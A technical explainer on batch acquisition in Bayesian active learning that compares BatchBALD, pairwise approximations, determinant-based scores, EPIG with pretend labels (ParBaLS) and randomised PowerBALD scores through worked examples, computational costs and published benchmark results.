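Computing the mutual information of two labels requires only c² joint probabilities, each averaged over the k posterior samples, so there are no long label configurations to list or sample. Both points must still use the same posterior samples, which means dropout masks have to stay fixed.

Scoring every pair of points in the pool takes about N²c²k/2 multiplications. Rubashevskii and colleagues give the complexity as O(N²kc + N(b + k)), though their formula for a pair requires another factor of c in the first term. Either way, the work barely depends on the batch size b, but it grows with the square of the pool size N. With 60,000 images, ten classes and 100 posterior samples, scoring all pairs takes 1.8 × 10^13 multiplications, about five times as many as BatchBALD needs for a batch of ten.

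Greedy selection doesn't need most of those pairs, because it only uses the ones that include a point already in the batch. It can keep a running score for each candidate and, after each pick, subtract the candidate's overlap with the new point. One update takes 6 × 10^8 multiplications, the same as BatchBALD's second step. A batch of ten takes about 5.5 × 10^9, nearly 700 times fewer than BatchBALD, and the total grows linearly with b. Computing the full table would only be worthwhile for batches of around half the pool.

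Measured times show a smaller but still large saving. On MNIST, Kirsch found k-BALD significantly faster than BatchBALD, with similar performance. Rubashevskii and colleagues timed theirs with an ensemble of five networks and a pool of about 50,000 images:

| Batch size | BALD | Large BatchBALD | BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 s | 18 s | 269 s |
| 20 | 5 s | 20 s | 839 s |

Doubling the batch tripled BatchBALD's time and left that of Large BatchBALD almost unchanged.

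### Copies of A

2-BALD is exact for two points because there are no triples to leave out, but errors can appear once a batch has a third point. The table gives the scores of batches made up entirely of points identical to A. It includes 3-BALD, which also keeps the three-way terms.

| Points identical to A | BatchBALD | 2-BALD | 3-BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.514 |
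| 3 | 0.598 | 0.439 | 0.598 |
| 4 | 0.639 | 0.142 | 0.777 |
| 5 | 0.663 | −0.377 | 1.211 |

Three points have three pairs, each sharing 0.222 nats, so 2-BALD is 1.104 − 0.665 = 0.439. Five points have ten pairs, and the score falls below zero, which is impossible for a real mutual information. The sum of BALD scores grows in proportion to the batch size b, while the number of pairs grows with b², so if each pair overlaps by a fixed amount, the score eventually becomes negative.

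3-BALD, which is one order higher, is exact for three points but then overestimates the joint score, the opposite error from the pairwise approximation. At four points its score already exceeds ln 2 = 0.693 nats, the most that any number of labels for A could provide, and it assigns 0.434 nats to the fifth copy, more than to the first.

Once the estimated gains of useful points turn negative, the method ranks uninformative points above them. Take a point C where every posterior sample puts the probability at 0.5. Its BALD score is zero and its label shares no information with any other label, so its gain is always zero. With two copies of A in the batch, a third has a 2-BALD gain of 0.368 − 0.444 = −0.075. The method therefore ranks C above the third copy, although the third copy would actually add 0.083 nats of information and C would add none.

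Rejecting a useful point that overlaps slightly with many others does more harm than rejecting a third copy of the same image. If a candidate has a BALD score of 0.368 and shares 0.02 nats with every chosen point, its computed gain is negative once the batch has 19 points, even if those overlaps are mostly the same information counted 19 times.

2-BALD also loses the 63% guarantee for greedy selection, which requires a score that has diminishing returns and never falls as points are added. The 2-BALD score does have diminishing returns, because adding a point to a batch never raises the score more than adding it to a smaller batch contained in the first. But the score can fall as points are added.

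The pairwise approximation can also overestimate the joint score. Suppose the parameters are the coin flips X and Y from the earlier example, and three labels reveal X, Y and whether they differ. Any two of these labels are independent, so every pairwise term is zero and 2-BALD scores the batch at 3 ln 2 = 2.079 nats. The true value is 2 ln 2 = 1.386 nats, because the third label follows from the other two. This kind of dependence is probably rarer in image pools than plain redundancy.

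### Where pairs do better than the joint estimate

The pairwise score never estimates the probability of a long label configuration, so it needs far fewer posterior samples, and the ln k ceiling does not apply to the total. The timings do not reflect this advantage.

In the orthant example with ten points, the true score is close to 6.93 nats. BatchBALD's estimate from 100 posterior samples is about 4.5, while 2-BALD's is about 6.66. 2-BALD falls slightly short because each BALD score is about 0.005 nats too low and each of the 45 pairs shows about 0.005 nats of spurious overlap, since two independent labels look slightly correlated by chance in a finite sample. For points that barely overlap, 2-BALD is much closer to the true score than BatchBALD's full enumeration.

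That chance correlation becomes a serious problem when there are few posterior samples. If an ensemble of five scores points that are as informative as A and have independent predictions, the average BALD estimate is about 0.30 nats and the average spurious overlap per pair is about 0.04 nats. With eight such points in the batch, the estimated gain from a ninth would average just below zero, even though it shares no information with the others. Greedy selection favours pairs with small chance overlap, so it would add somewhat more points before the estimated gain fell below zero.

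Researchers who estimate the entropy of a molecule's possible shapes use the same expansion and have run into the same problem. *Entropy Estimation* notes that stopping at pairs leaves a quadratically growing number of terms, many of which only add noise. It describes an alternative, the maximum information spanning tree, which keeps only the b − 1 pairs that link all b variables with the most total mutual information. *Self-Consistent Framework Connecting Experimental Proxies of Protein Dynamics with Configurational Entropy* derives this method from the expansion for three variables. In the formula for TC above, dropping the conditional term I(y₂; y₃ | y₁), which can't be negative, leaves two pairs and gives an upper bound on the entropy. The bound is tightest when the pair left out is the one with the least mutual information.

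Applied to a batch of labels, the tree would subtract only a new point's overlap with one chosen point, so no gain could be negative. But it would overvalue redundant points. Each copy of A after the first would add 0.146 nats, so five copies would score 0.953 nats, when the true score is 0.663. A third copy would rank above C but below B.

### A question about the printed formula

*Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* writes its correction as a sum over every i and every j ≠ i. Taken literally, this sum includes both I(y₁; y₂) and I(y₂; y₁), so it subtracts each overlap twice. The third version, from 16 February 2023, still has this sum. It may be a notational error, because the surrounding text presents the formula as a truncation of the exact expansion, and double counting would make it wrong even for two points.

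The difference affects how to interpret the results. A and A' would score 0.736 − 0.444 = 0.293 nats, less than A alone, so the method would choose an uninformative point over even one copy. That could help by accident on a pool of near-copies, where the second copy adds no new label. The paper's formulas don't show which version produced its results.

### Large BatchBALD on images and text

Rubashevskii and colleagues compared accuracy for a given number of labels, averaged over five runs. Most of the main experiments used ensembles of five networks, and the text experiments used dropout.

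With small batches, Large BatchBALD's pairwise score usually beat top-b selection with BALD. On MNIST it was slightly better than BALD and close to BatchBALD. Its lead over BALD was larger on a version of Repeated MNIST in which each image appeared four times, though it did slightly worse than random choice for the first few hundred labels. On Street View house numbers with batches of 50, it beat both BALD and random choice, while BALD was worse than random for the first 2,000 labels. On photograph datasets with each image repeated four times, it was only slightly ahead of BALD with ten classes (CIFAR-10) but clearly ahead with 100 (CIFAR-100).

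The text data was AG News, a set of 120,000 sentences from news articles in four categories. DistilBERT, a small language model, classified them. Each sentence gets a single label, so the calculation is the same as for images. With batches of ten, Large BatchBALD did better than BALD, BatchBALD and the simpler baselines.

Large BatchBALD did less well with larger batches. On AG News, its advantage over BALD and BatchBALD disappeared with batches of 50. The paper suggests that performance may saturate without added randomness, or that having few classes and a lot of data makes the problem harder. On MNIST and Repeated MNIST, Large BatchBALD and BALD were about equally accurate with larger batches. This would be expected if the subtracted overlaps had outgrown the scores, but the evidence is mixed. On house numbers, Large BatchBALD still outperformed BALD with batches of 100, although BALD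 did no better than random selection there.

Oddly, the approximation sometimes beat the method it approximates, as on AG News with batches of ten and on MNIST with dropout from about 200 labels onwards. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, Large BatchBALD beat BALD while BatchBALD only matched it. With an ensemble of five networks, BatchBALD's score can't exceed ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats, and a few informative images can be enough to reach that limit. The pairwise score has no such limit, which may have helped it in the ensemble experiments but can't fully explain the dropout results.

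Randomly perturbing the scores further improved Large BatchBALD in most of the experiments. Across all eleven datasets, randomised BALD did about as well as randomised Large BatchBALD, so it is doubtful that the pairwise terms are worth computing when the scores are randomised.

### Letting the approximation set the batch size

Since the pairwise score is exact for two points but becomes less accurate as more are added, Kirsch proposes choosing the batch size dynamically. The algorithm compares the 2-BALD and 3-BALD scores as the batch grows and stops adding points when they diverge. With copies of A, the scores agree at two points but differ at three, where 2-BALD gives 0.439 and 3-BALD gives 0.598. This happens well before either score turns negative.

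A three-way term needs c³ joint probabilities, or 10^5 multiplications with ten classes and 100 posterior samples. A batch of ten contains 120 triples, so checking the batch takes very little compute. However, checking only the selected batch can miss the failure the check is meant to catch. If the algorithm has rejected a third copy of A in favour of C, the batch of A, A' and C scores 0.514 under both formulas, because C shares no information with the others. The formulas disagree about the rejected point, which has a gain of −0.075 under 2-BALD and 0.083 under 3-BALD.

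The comparison therefore has to include candidates that were passed over, especially those with high BALD scores. Checking the whole pool throughout a batch of ten would take about 2 × 10^11 multiplications, roughly 40 times as many as 2-BALD and a seventeenth as many as BatchBALD. Checking a hundred high-scoring candidates per step would take far less computation and would probably catch most of the errors. A negative estimated gain for any candidate also reveals an error without extra computation, since the exact gain cannot be negative.

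The user still has to choose how much disagreement between the two scores to tolerate, and a strict limit means smaller batches and more retraining. The scores can also agree when both are wrong. They use the same posterior samples, so a bad approximation to the posterior affects both in the same way, and neither can detect a dependence that only appears among four or more labels.

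## Avoiding the joint label distribution

The pairwise scores shorten BatchBALD's calculation but still estimate the same quantity, the information that a batch of labels gives about the parameters. Other methods avoid the c^b label configurations by calculating something different. Ober and colleagues score the predicted probabilities instead of the labels. Hu and Mussmann fill in pretend labels and update the model on them. PowerBALD scores each point separately and uses randomness to spread out the batch.

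### Scoring probabilities instead of labels

The probability that a model gives to a class varies from one posterior sample to the next. In *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, Ober and colleagues look for the batch whose predicted probabilities have the highest joint entropy. Probabilities are continuous, so there are no configurations to list, but their joint entropy depends on the shape of their distribution. The paper therefore assumes that the probabilities are jointly Gaussian and that those for different classes are independent. Up to constants, the score is then

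Σ ln det C_y, summing over the classes y,

where C_y is a b × b matrix. Its entry for points i and j is the covariance, across the posterior, between their probabilities of class y.

For two points, the determinant is the product of their variances minus the square of their covariance. In the running example, A's probability of label 1 has a variance of 0.16 and B's has 0.09. Their covariance is zero, so the determinant is 0.0144. A and A' have a covariance of 0.16, the same as their variances, so their determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The method therefore picks A and B. In general, adding a point multiplies each determinant by the variance that remains after predicting the point linearly from those already chosen.

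The determinant combines the correlations between all pairs of points consistently, so unlike 2-BALD, it doesn't count the same overlap several times. But it misses dependence that appears only among three or more points. For example, if three labels reveal coin flip X, coin flip Y, and whether X and Y differ, all the covariances are zero, so the batch scores as highly as three independent flips even though any two of the labels determine the third.

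The criterion also ignores label noise, which is why it avoids choosing the same location twice, but this can make it prefer a much less informative point. For example, a point D might have a probability of label 1 that alternates between 0.51 and 0.49 across the four samples. Its label would provide 0.0002 nats, while a second label for A would provide 0.146 nats, yet the determinant is positive for A with D and zero for A with A'.

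The assumption that classes are independent is false, because the probabilities of all classes add up to one. With two classes this doesn't affect the ranking, since both matrices are the same and the score doubles. With ten, adding up logarithms can distort the ranking. For example, if the samples disagree about whether an image is a 4 or a 9, with a variance of 0.1 for each of those classes and 0.000001 for the other eight, the score is −115. Another image, whose ten probabilities all average 0.1 with a variance of 0.001, scores −69 and ranks higher, although its BALD score is only about a quarter as high.

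No known efficient algorithm finds the largest determinant, so the method picks points greedily. With known covariances, this takes on the order of Nb² steps per class. For most models, the method has to estimate the covariances from k posterior samples, and Ober and colleagues give the total number of steps as O(kcN + cb²N). The first term should also include a factor of b, because each newly chosen point needs its covariance with every candidate. Even with that factor, choosing ten of 60,000 images with ten classes and 100 posterior samples takes about 6.6 × 10^8 multiplications, while BatchBALD takes more than 5,000 times as many. The 63% guarantee does not carry over, because the variance of a probability is at most 0.25 and every added point therefore lowers the score.

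Too few posterior samples cause a different problem here. The k samples vary around their mean in at most k − 1 independent directions, so every determinant is zero once b reaches k. This limit is looser than BatchBALD's ceiling of ln k nats, since 100 samples are in principle enough to rank batches of up to 99 points. But the estimates can become unstable at smaller batch sizes.

The paper's remedy is Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix and sets the proportions from the data. To save time, the algorithm calculates these proportions on a random subset of the pool. Shrinkage acts like a little independent noise at every point, so it also gives copies some value. If the pool consists of A, A' and D, a 10% mixture raises the determinant to 0.0032 for A with A' and 0.0017 for A with D, so the algorithm chooses the copy A' over D. Shrinkage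 also raises the tiny variances in the ten-class example, which reduces that distortion.

Ober and colleagues tested the criterion on CIFAR-10 photographs with a small convolutional network, starting from 50 random labels and repeating each experiment five times. It was slightly more accurate than BatchBALD when choosing one point at a time. With batches of 10 and 50, it was clearly faster and again more accurate. However, the results plot accuracy against the time spent choosing points, so it is hard to tell how many labels the method saved. They also compared it only with BatchBALD, so the experiment doesn't show whether the determinant works better than ways of spreading out a batch that need less computation.

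Determinants are now popular where covariances are easy to obtain. *Dataset-aware entropy-maximized active learning for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) uses one to choose atomic structures for training, with covariances between numerical descriptors of the structures instead of class probabilities. For d descriptors, scoring a candidate takes on the order of d² steps, regardless of the dataset's size. The paper contrasts this with picking the point farthest from all earlier ones, which can select a candidate that is far from every individual point even when the data already cover its direction well.

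*BayesAME* (2026), which chooses test questions for evaluating a model, goes beyond greedy selection by drawing several starting batches at random and then improving them by swapping one question at a time. The random draw uses the covariance matrix to favour questions that differ. Each swap needs only a small update to the existing calculation. The same search could improve a batch chosen for labelling.

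### Expected predictive information gain

Hu and Mussmann's method, ParBaLS (Partial Batch Label Sampling), keeps the labels but changes what they should be informative about. Its score is EPIG, which averages the mutual information between a candidate's label y and the label y* of a target input x*, drawn from the inputs that the model will have to predict:

EPIG(x) = average over x* of I(y; y*).

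MacKay introduced the idea in 1992 as mean marginal information gain, according to *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021). Bickford Smith and colleagues show why the target matters with a Gaussian process that has to predict a function between 0 and 1. If the observations are at M, 2M, and so on up to M², their BALD score tends to infinity as M grows, while the information they give about the function between 0 and 1 tends to zero. The points are far from one another, so each reveals something new about the function, but they are also far from the region of interest.

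Information about the target labels lowers expected log loss. Calculating EPIG requires only the c² joint probabilities of each pair of labels, averaged over the posterior samples. The target inputs need no labels, and can be a random sample of the pool if the pool resembles the data the model will be used on.

In the running example, suppose half the target inputs are copies of A and half are copies of B. A label for A shares 0.222 nats of information with the label of another copy of A and none with a label for B, so A has an EPIG of 0.111 nats. B has an EPIG of 0.033 nats, because two labels for B share 0.066 nats.

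### Filling in pretend labels

Extending EPIG to a batch in the way that BatchBALD extends BALD would bring back the joint distribution of the batch's labels, with the target's label added to it. Hu and Mussmann instead imitate labelling one point at a time:

1. Train a Bayesian model on the labelled data, and make m copies of it.
2. For each copy, draw a complete set of pretend labels for the pool from the model's joint distribution. Labels within a set are correlated, while different sets are independent.
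3. Compute every candidate's EPIG under each of the m models, average the results, and add the best candidate to the batch.
4. Retrain each model with the new point and its pretend label from that model's set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the batch has b points, then discard the pretend labels and send the batch to the annotators.

After A joins the batch, for instance, one set may give it label 1 and another label 0. In either case, the EPIG of A' falls to 0.031 nats and B's stays at 0.033, so ParBaLS picks B. ParBaLS can still pick a repeat when using EPIG. With the noisier version of B, whose probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, B's score is 0.016 nats, so ParBaLS picks A', the copy of A.

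The pretend labels preserve the dependence between a candidate and the whole partial batch because each model is trained on a complete set of labels for the chosen points. EPIG discards the dependence among the target inputs by scoring them separately and averaging. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* also describes a joint version, JEPIG, which scores a whole set of test inputs together.

BatchBALD also conditions on pretend labels, but by reweighting the original k posterior samples. As the batch grows, nearly all the weight can end up on one sample. ParBaLS draws new posterior samples after each pretend label. In the orthant example, the new samples would concentrate in the orthants that agree with the pretend labels, however few of the original samples were there.

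This requires b × m rounds of retraining, or 200 for a batch of 20 with the m = 10 used in the main experiments. For a deep network this would defeat one of the purposes of batching, since choosing 20 points one at a time would require only 20 retrainings. ParBaLS reduces the number of times annotators have to wait for the model, and makes sense when retraining takes little compute. Hu and Mussmann use Bayesian logistic regression on features from a pretrained network, so the large network processes each image or text only once. The m models can also train in parallel.

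Scoring takes a lot of computation too. The experiments use 10,000 candidates, 1,000 target inputs and 400 posterior samples. With two classes, a batch of 20 needs about 3.2 × 10^12 multiplications, nearly as many as BatchBALD needs for ten MNIST images. The computation grows with the square of the number of classes, so the paper turns its image and text datasets into two-class problems.

Hu and Mussmann's error bound, which also applies to BatchBALD's sampled step, shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of label sets. With ten sets the bound is very weak. For two classes, 10,000 candidates and 95% confidence, it guarantees only that the chosen point's EPIG is within 1.08 nats of the best, even though no candidate's EPIG can exceed 0.693 nats. Reducing the bound to 0.05 nats would take about 4,700 sets.

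In practice a few sets seem to be enough. The table shows the final accuracy on three datasets, averaged over five runs.

| Pretend labels | Airline satisfaction | Credit card fraud | CIFAR-10, one class against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of most likely labels | 89.34% | 93.45% | 93.40% |
| m = 5 | 89.45% | 93.37% | 93.80% |
| m = 10 | 89.35% | 93.45% | 94.90% |
| m = 20 | 89.70% | 93.49% | 94.17% |

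Most of these differences are smaller than the reported uncertainty. ParBaLS-MAP, which uses one set of most likely labels, reduces the work by a factor of m, but its estimate of a candidate's value is biased because it treats guesses as certain. It did somewhat worse than the sampled version across all the experiments. In another test, ParBaLS with batches of 20 mostly matched using EPIG to choose 200 points one at a time, and did better than top-b selection. This is good evidence that the pretend labels work, at least for linear models.

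Tabular foundation models can use a new label without retraining, because they are trained in advance on many tables to predict a row's label from labelled rows in their input. *When, Where, How* (2026) uses one to compute a version of EPIG called EPIC (Expected Predictive Information Gain in Context). For each candidate row, the method adds the row to the input with each possible label in turn and measures how much the predictions for the target rows change. ParBaLS could add its pretend labels in the same way, which would remove its most compute-intensive step, retraining, for tabular data.

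ParBaLS could also use scores other than EPIG. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, derive scores for many losses, including a weighted EPIG for cases where mistakes on some classes matter more. In tests with random forests on three small datasets, where two classes in each had 50 times the weight of the others, weighted EPIG gave a lower weighted loss than ordinary EPIG. Their method scores points one at a time, so building a batch requires a separate procedure.

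### Randomising single-point scores

PowerBALD needs no joint probabilities and no extra training. It computes each point's BALD score once, raises it to a power β, and draws b points without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the powered scores. The choice is uniformly random when β = 0 and approaches top-b selection as β grows. Kirsch and Gal (2021) gave the first version of the formula in *PowerEvaluationBALD*, and Kirsch and colleagues developed it in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*.

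The draw takes one line of code, which adds independent Gumbel noise with scale 1/β to the logarithm of each score and takes the b highest totals. This is equivalent to giving each point an alarm that rings after a random exponential waiting time, with a rate equal to the point's score raised to the power β. The chance that a point's alarm rings first is its share of the total rate, which is the probability that PowerBALD requires. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so after one alarm rings, the others continue as if they had just started, and the next to ring is a draw from the remaining points. A standard Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time with rate one, so ranking the noisy log scores from highest to lowest is the same as ranking the alarms from earliest to latest.

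Adding the noise to something other than the log score gives two variants:

| Method | What the noise perturbs | Probability of drawing a point |
|---|---|---|
| PowerBALD | Logarithm of the score s | proportional to s^β |
| SoftmaxBALD | Score s | proportional to e^(βs) |
| SoftRankBALD | Minus the logarithm of the rank r | proportional to r^(−β) |

PowerBALD never draws a point with a score of zero while points with positive scores remain. SoftmaxBALD can, because with ten classes and β = 1 a point with the highest possible score is only ten times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of zero. SoftRankBALD uses only the order of the scores, which helps if the order is reliable but the values are not.

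### Why noise helps

The noise is justified because a point's current score poorly predicts its score a few labels later. In the MNIST experiment mentioned earlier, which started with 20 labels, Kirsch and colleagues found that after about 50 more, the ranking of the initial top 1% of images was negatively correlated with their original ranking. Images that had been the most informative became the least informative because the network had since learned from similar ones. When the network started with 120 labels, the two rankings became uncorrelated instead.

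In another experiment, Kirsch and colleagues froze the scores and kept choosing images from the old ranking. When they froze the scores at 20 labels, accuracy matched that of fresh scores until about 40 labels and then fell behind. When they froze them at 120 labels, the next 50 images were as good as those chosen with fresh scores. Top-b selection therefore hurts accuracy mostly early in training, so they suggest using larger batches later.

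Gumbel noise is a crude model of these changes. Labelling one image lowers the scores of similar images together, while PowerBALD perturbs every score independently. It uses the individual scores but ignores all dependence between points, so it can't detect copies. When choosing two points from A, its copy A' and B, it picks both copies 52% of the time with β = 1 and 99% of the time with β = 8, compared with 33% for random choice.

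The noise is more useful in a large pool where the highest-scoring points are similar. Suppose 20 near-copies each have a BALD score of 0.4 nats and 980 other points each have 0.1. Top-b selection fills a batch of ten with near-copies. PowerBALD with β = 1 picks fewer than one near-copy on average, but with β = 8 almost every pick is again a near-copy. The best value of β depends on how much the high-scoring points overlap, which cannot be determined from the scores alone.

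This may explain why researchers disagree about the default value of β. Kirsch and colleagues recommend β = 1 and found PowerBALD and SoftmaxBALD fairly insensitive to it, though SoftRankBALD was much more sensitive. Hu and Mussmann found that no single default worked well across their datasets, and pointed out that tuning β would use up the labels that active learning is supposed to save. *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools* (2025) used β = 4 for batches of 10 and β = 8 for batches of 100.

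### Acquisition times

Kirsch and colleagues timed the selection of a batch from 10,000 points with ten classes, excluding training time. BALD and BatchBALD used 20 dropout samples. BADGE, another batch method, picks points whose predicted labels would change the network in different ways.

| Batch size | Top-b BALD | Randomised BALD | BADGE | BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 9.2 s | 566 s |
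| 100 | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 82.1 s | 5,364 s |
| 500 | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 409.3 s | 29,984 s |

BatchBALD took over eight hours to choose 500 points. With 20 posterior samples, its score for the whole batch cannot exceed ln 20 = 3.00 nats, an average of 0.006 nats per point, so it must have spent most of that time choosing between candidates whose estimated gains were close to zero.

The fast method lost little accuracy in these experiments. On Repeated MNIST with four copies of every image, PowerBALD and SoftRankBALD with β = 1 nearly matched BatchBALD, even though they chose ten images per batch and BatchBALD chose five. PowerBALD with β = 8 did better than BatchBALD, but only after tuning. On traffic-camera images with duplicates and unbalanced classes, PowerBALD with batches of 100 performed almost the same as BADGE and slightly better than BALD, though over only three trials.

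The published version, *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2023), asks when computationally intensive batch methods are worth using. These results do not settle the question, because BatchBALD had to use small batches or few posterior samples. They do show that any slower method should at least beat randomised scores before anyone uses it.

### Aiming a joint score at an evaluation set

Kirsch and Gal's report also describes a joint score, BatchEvaluationBALD, to address the fact that BALD doesn't account for what the model will have to predict. It measures the information about the parameters that the batch's labels share with the labels of an evaluation set, which can be the pool itself. Kirsch and Gal estimate it by training a second model that also learns from the first model's predictions for the evaluation set, then subtracting the batch's BatchBALD score under the second model from its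 score under the first. A batch scores highly if its labels are uncertain now but would become predictable once the model had been trained on the evaluation labels. An outlier scores low because its label would stay uncertain under both models.

Kirsch and Gal write that this score can be negative, because mutual information between three variables can be. But if labels are independent given the parameters, the score equals the ordinary mutual information between the batch's labels and the evaluation labels, which is never negative. A negative value would then indicate an error in the estimate, perhaps because the second model only roughly approximates a Bayesian update.

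This score accounts for both the dependence within the batch and the evaluation set as a whole. But it needs two BatchBALD calculations and an extra model, so it has to deal with the label configurations again, with twice the computation. In a small test on MNIST with every image duplicated, it did better than BatchBALD. PowerBALD, and a version of the evaluation score with the same kind of random draw, did equally well with far less computation. With larger batches, the evaluation version did better than PowerBALD, which suggests that the choice of target can still matter when the batch's diversity comes from random draws.

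## Choosing a method and spotting when it goes wrong

Choosing a batch method involves deciding what the labels should be informative about and how to account for the overlap between them. In a comparison by Hu and Mussmann, the first decision mattered more.

The experiments tested the Bayesian methods on 11 datasets: three image, three text and five tabular. Every method used the same Bayesian logistic regression with k = 400, trained on fixed features for images and text. There were three labelling setups. Two started from either 100 or 20 random labels and added ten batches of 20, and the third started from 100 and added ten batches of ten. Each combination was run with ten random seeds.

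BatchBALD's results cover only batches of 10. With batches of 20, it did not complete one round in the time ParBaLS took to complete all ten rounds.

| Method | Highest mean accuracy | Highest or statistically tied | Loss rate against its toughest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParBaLS with EPIG | 58.40% | 99.72% | 1.38% |
| ParBaLS-MAP with EPIG | 14.60% | 93.39% | 9.64% |
| SoftRankEPIG | 7.44% | 64.46% | 41.32% |
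| Top-b EPIG | 4.41% | 68.32% | 47.11% |
| BatchBALD (b = 10 only) | 1.65% | 51.24% | 65.29% |
| Top-b BALD | 1.10% | 33.33% | 74.38% |
| PowerBALD | 0.83% | 50.96% | 51.79% |

The paper reports 330 evaluations, but these percentages fit a total of 363, with 121 for BatchBALD. That is 11 evaluations for every ten rounds, so the total probably includes evaluations made before the first round. If so, 11 of BatchBALD's 62 ties came before it had chosen anything. A tie means only that ten seeds did not show a significant difference.

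### How much of the gap comes from batching

The leaderboard compares EPIG with BALD as well as one batching method with another. The final accuracies for batches of ten, averaged over the 11 datasets, help to separate the two:

| Score | Top-b selection | Batch method |
|---|---|---|
| BALD | 75.7% | 77.0% (BatchBALD) |
| EPIG | 78.9% | 80.1% (ParBaLS) |

Accounting for overlap added 1.3 points for BALD and 1.2 for EPIG. Switching from BALD to EPIG added more than three points, with or without a batch method. Top-b EPIG, which ignores overlap, did better than BatchBALD on eight of the 11 datasets. Hu and Mussmann give a BatchBALD-style joint score for EPIG but do not test it, so their results don't show whether pretend labels work better than a joint score for the same target.

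Random choice averaged 77.3%, slightly more than BatchBALD, and finished ahead of it on six datasets. The largest gap was on Yelp reviews, where random choice reached 75.4% and BatchBALD 70.8%. BatchBALD may have done worse there because it picked outliers. The Yelp features have 168 dimensions, so 200 labels leave many of the model's weights uncertain, and an unusual review can reveal a lot about weights that hardly affect ordinary reviews. CoreSet, which picks points far from the labelled ones, did even worse on Yelp, at 68.9%.

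Confidence sampling, a much simpler rule that picks the points whose most likely class has the lowest probability, did as well as ParBaLS with batches of ten, averaging 80.1%. Over all three budgets, ParBaLS was best or tied for best in 87.60% of the evaluations against non-Bayesian methods, compared with 71.35% for confidence sampling. Confidence sampling needs no joint probabilities because it uses only the averaged prediction for each point. Like predictive entropy, it would do worse on data with very noisy labels.

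### Matching the method to the project

| Situation | First method to try |
|---|---|
| Labels return quickly and the model is cheap to update | EPIG, one point at a time |
| Linear model on fixed features, few classes, batches of tens | ParBaLS with EPIG |
| Deep network, few classes, batches of up to about ten | BatchBALD |
| Deep network, few classes, batches of tens | 2-BALD, with a check for negative gains |
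| Many classes, or batches of hundreds | Randomised scores |
| Posterior samples give poor joint predictions | Confidence sampling |

The first two rows are possible only if retraining is fast enough, so a faster way to update the model can let a project use a method higher in the table. In *Fast Bayesian Updates for Deep Learning*, Herde, Huang and colleagues (2022) update only the last layer of a network when new labels arrive. They found this competitive with full retraining for networks whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process. The same update could replace the retraining step inside ParBaLS.

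In BatchBALD, the joint score of a batch of b points cannot exceed the sum of the b highest BALD scores, so that sum gives a quick check on whether the batch size is safe for a given k. If the sum is well below the ceiling of ln k, the ceiling does not limit the batch. With 100 posterior samples, the ceiling is 4.61 nats. Ten points at 0.3 nats each add up to 3.0, which leaves some room. Ten points at 0.6 add up to 6.0, so the batch may reach the ceiling unless the information from the points overlaps a lot.

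More classes make everything except the single-point scores harder to compute. With 1,000 classes, one label can carry up to 6.91 nats of information, more than 100 posterior samples can represent. The mutual information of two labels requires a million joint probabilities, and both 2-BALD and EPIG calculate it for many pairs. Randomised BALD and confidence sampling need only 1,000 averaged probabilities per point.

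### Whether randomised scores need tuning

Randomised scores are the easiest batch method to use, provided the default β = 1 works. Kirsch and colleagues recommend this default, but Hu and Mussmann found no default that suited all their datasets. Kirsch and colleagues also see no reason to keep using top-b selection, which never did better than randomised selection in their experiments.

For BALD, the results partly agree. Hu and Mussmann score each method by taking the share of rounds in which it significantly beat each rival, subtracting the share in which it significantly lost, and adding up the results across rivals. Top-b BALD scored −5.34. All three randomised versions scored higher, and PowerBALD was the best of them at −0.14. With batches of ten, PowerBALD also had a slightly higher average accuracy than BatchBALD, 77.7% against 77.0%.

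For EPIG, two of the three kinds of noise did worse than top-b selection, which scored +1.77. SoftmaxEPIG scored −0.50 and PowerEPIG −1.63, while SoftRankEPIG improved on top-b with +2.01. PowerEPIG's average accuracy with batches of ten was 77.3%, the same as random choice.

A large pool can produce this result even if the scores are good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates each score 0.2 nats and the rest score 0.01. With β = 1, the power rule makes its first draw from the top 100 only 17% of the time, because the other 9,900 have more total weight. With β = 4, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. The soft-rank rule with β = 1 does so about 53% of the time, whatever the scores are.

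One experiment by Kirsch and colleagues also suggests that β matters. In 400 trials, they used power sampling to choose data for estimating a treatment's effects on infants' health. Power sampling did about as well as random choice at β = 0.1 and improved as β increased.

Without tuning β or collecting any labels, you can calculate how often a given value would draw from the top 1% of the pool. This shows when the default β selects points almost at random, but not which β is best.

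### Whether the posterior gives usable joint predictions

Every method that corrects for overlap relies on the posterior samples to show which labels are related. A model can predict single points well and still get these relationships wrong. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the next flip. Over two flips, the fair coin has four equally likely outcomes, while the other can only give two heads or two tails.

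One test of popular methods used random two-class problems with two-dimensional inputs. A small neural network generated the labels, so the true probabilities were known. Each method's error was the KL divergence of its predictions from those probabilities, first for one label and then for ten labels jointly.

| Method | Error for one label | Error for ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
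| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A single network treats all labels as independent, so it provides no information about overlap. Dropout and ordinary ensembles did barely better on ten labels. Prior functions, which are fixed random functions added to each member of an ensemble, reduced the joint error by 26% because they keep the members' predictions different where data is scarce. Stochastic-gradient MCMC, which draws samples by adding noise to the training updates, reduced it by 31% but took orders of magnitude more computation. In a separate decision task, performance depended strongly on the quality of joint predictions but not significantly on the quality of single predictions.

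These were toy problems, but *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) found the same pattern on real data. After tuning, the methods had similar accuracy on single predictions but differed significantly on joint ones.

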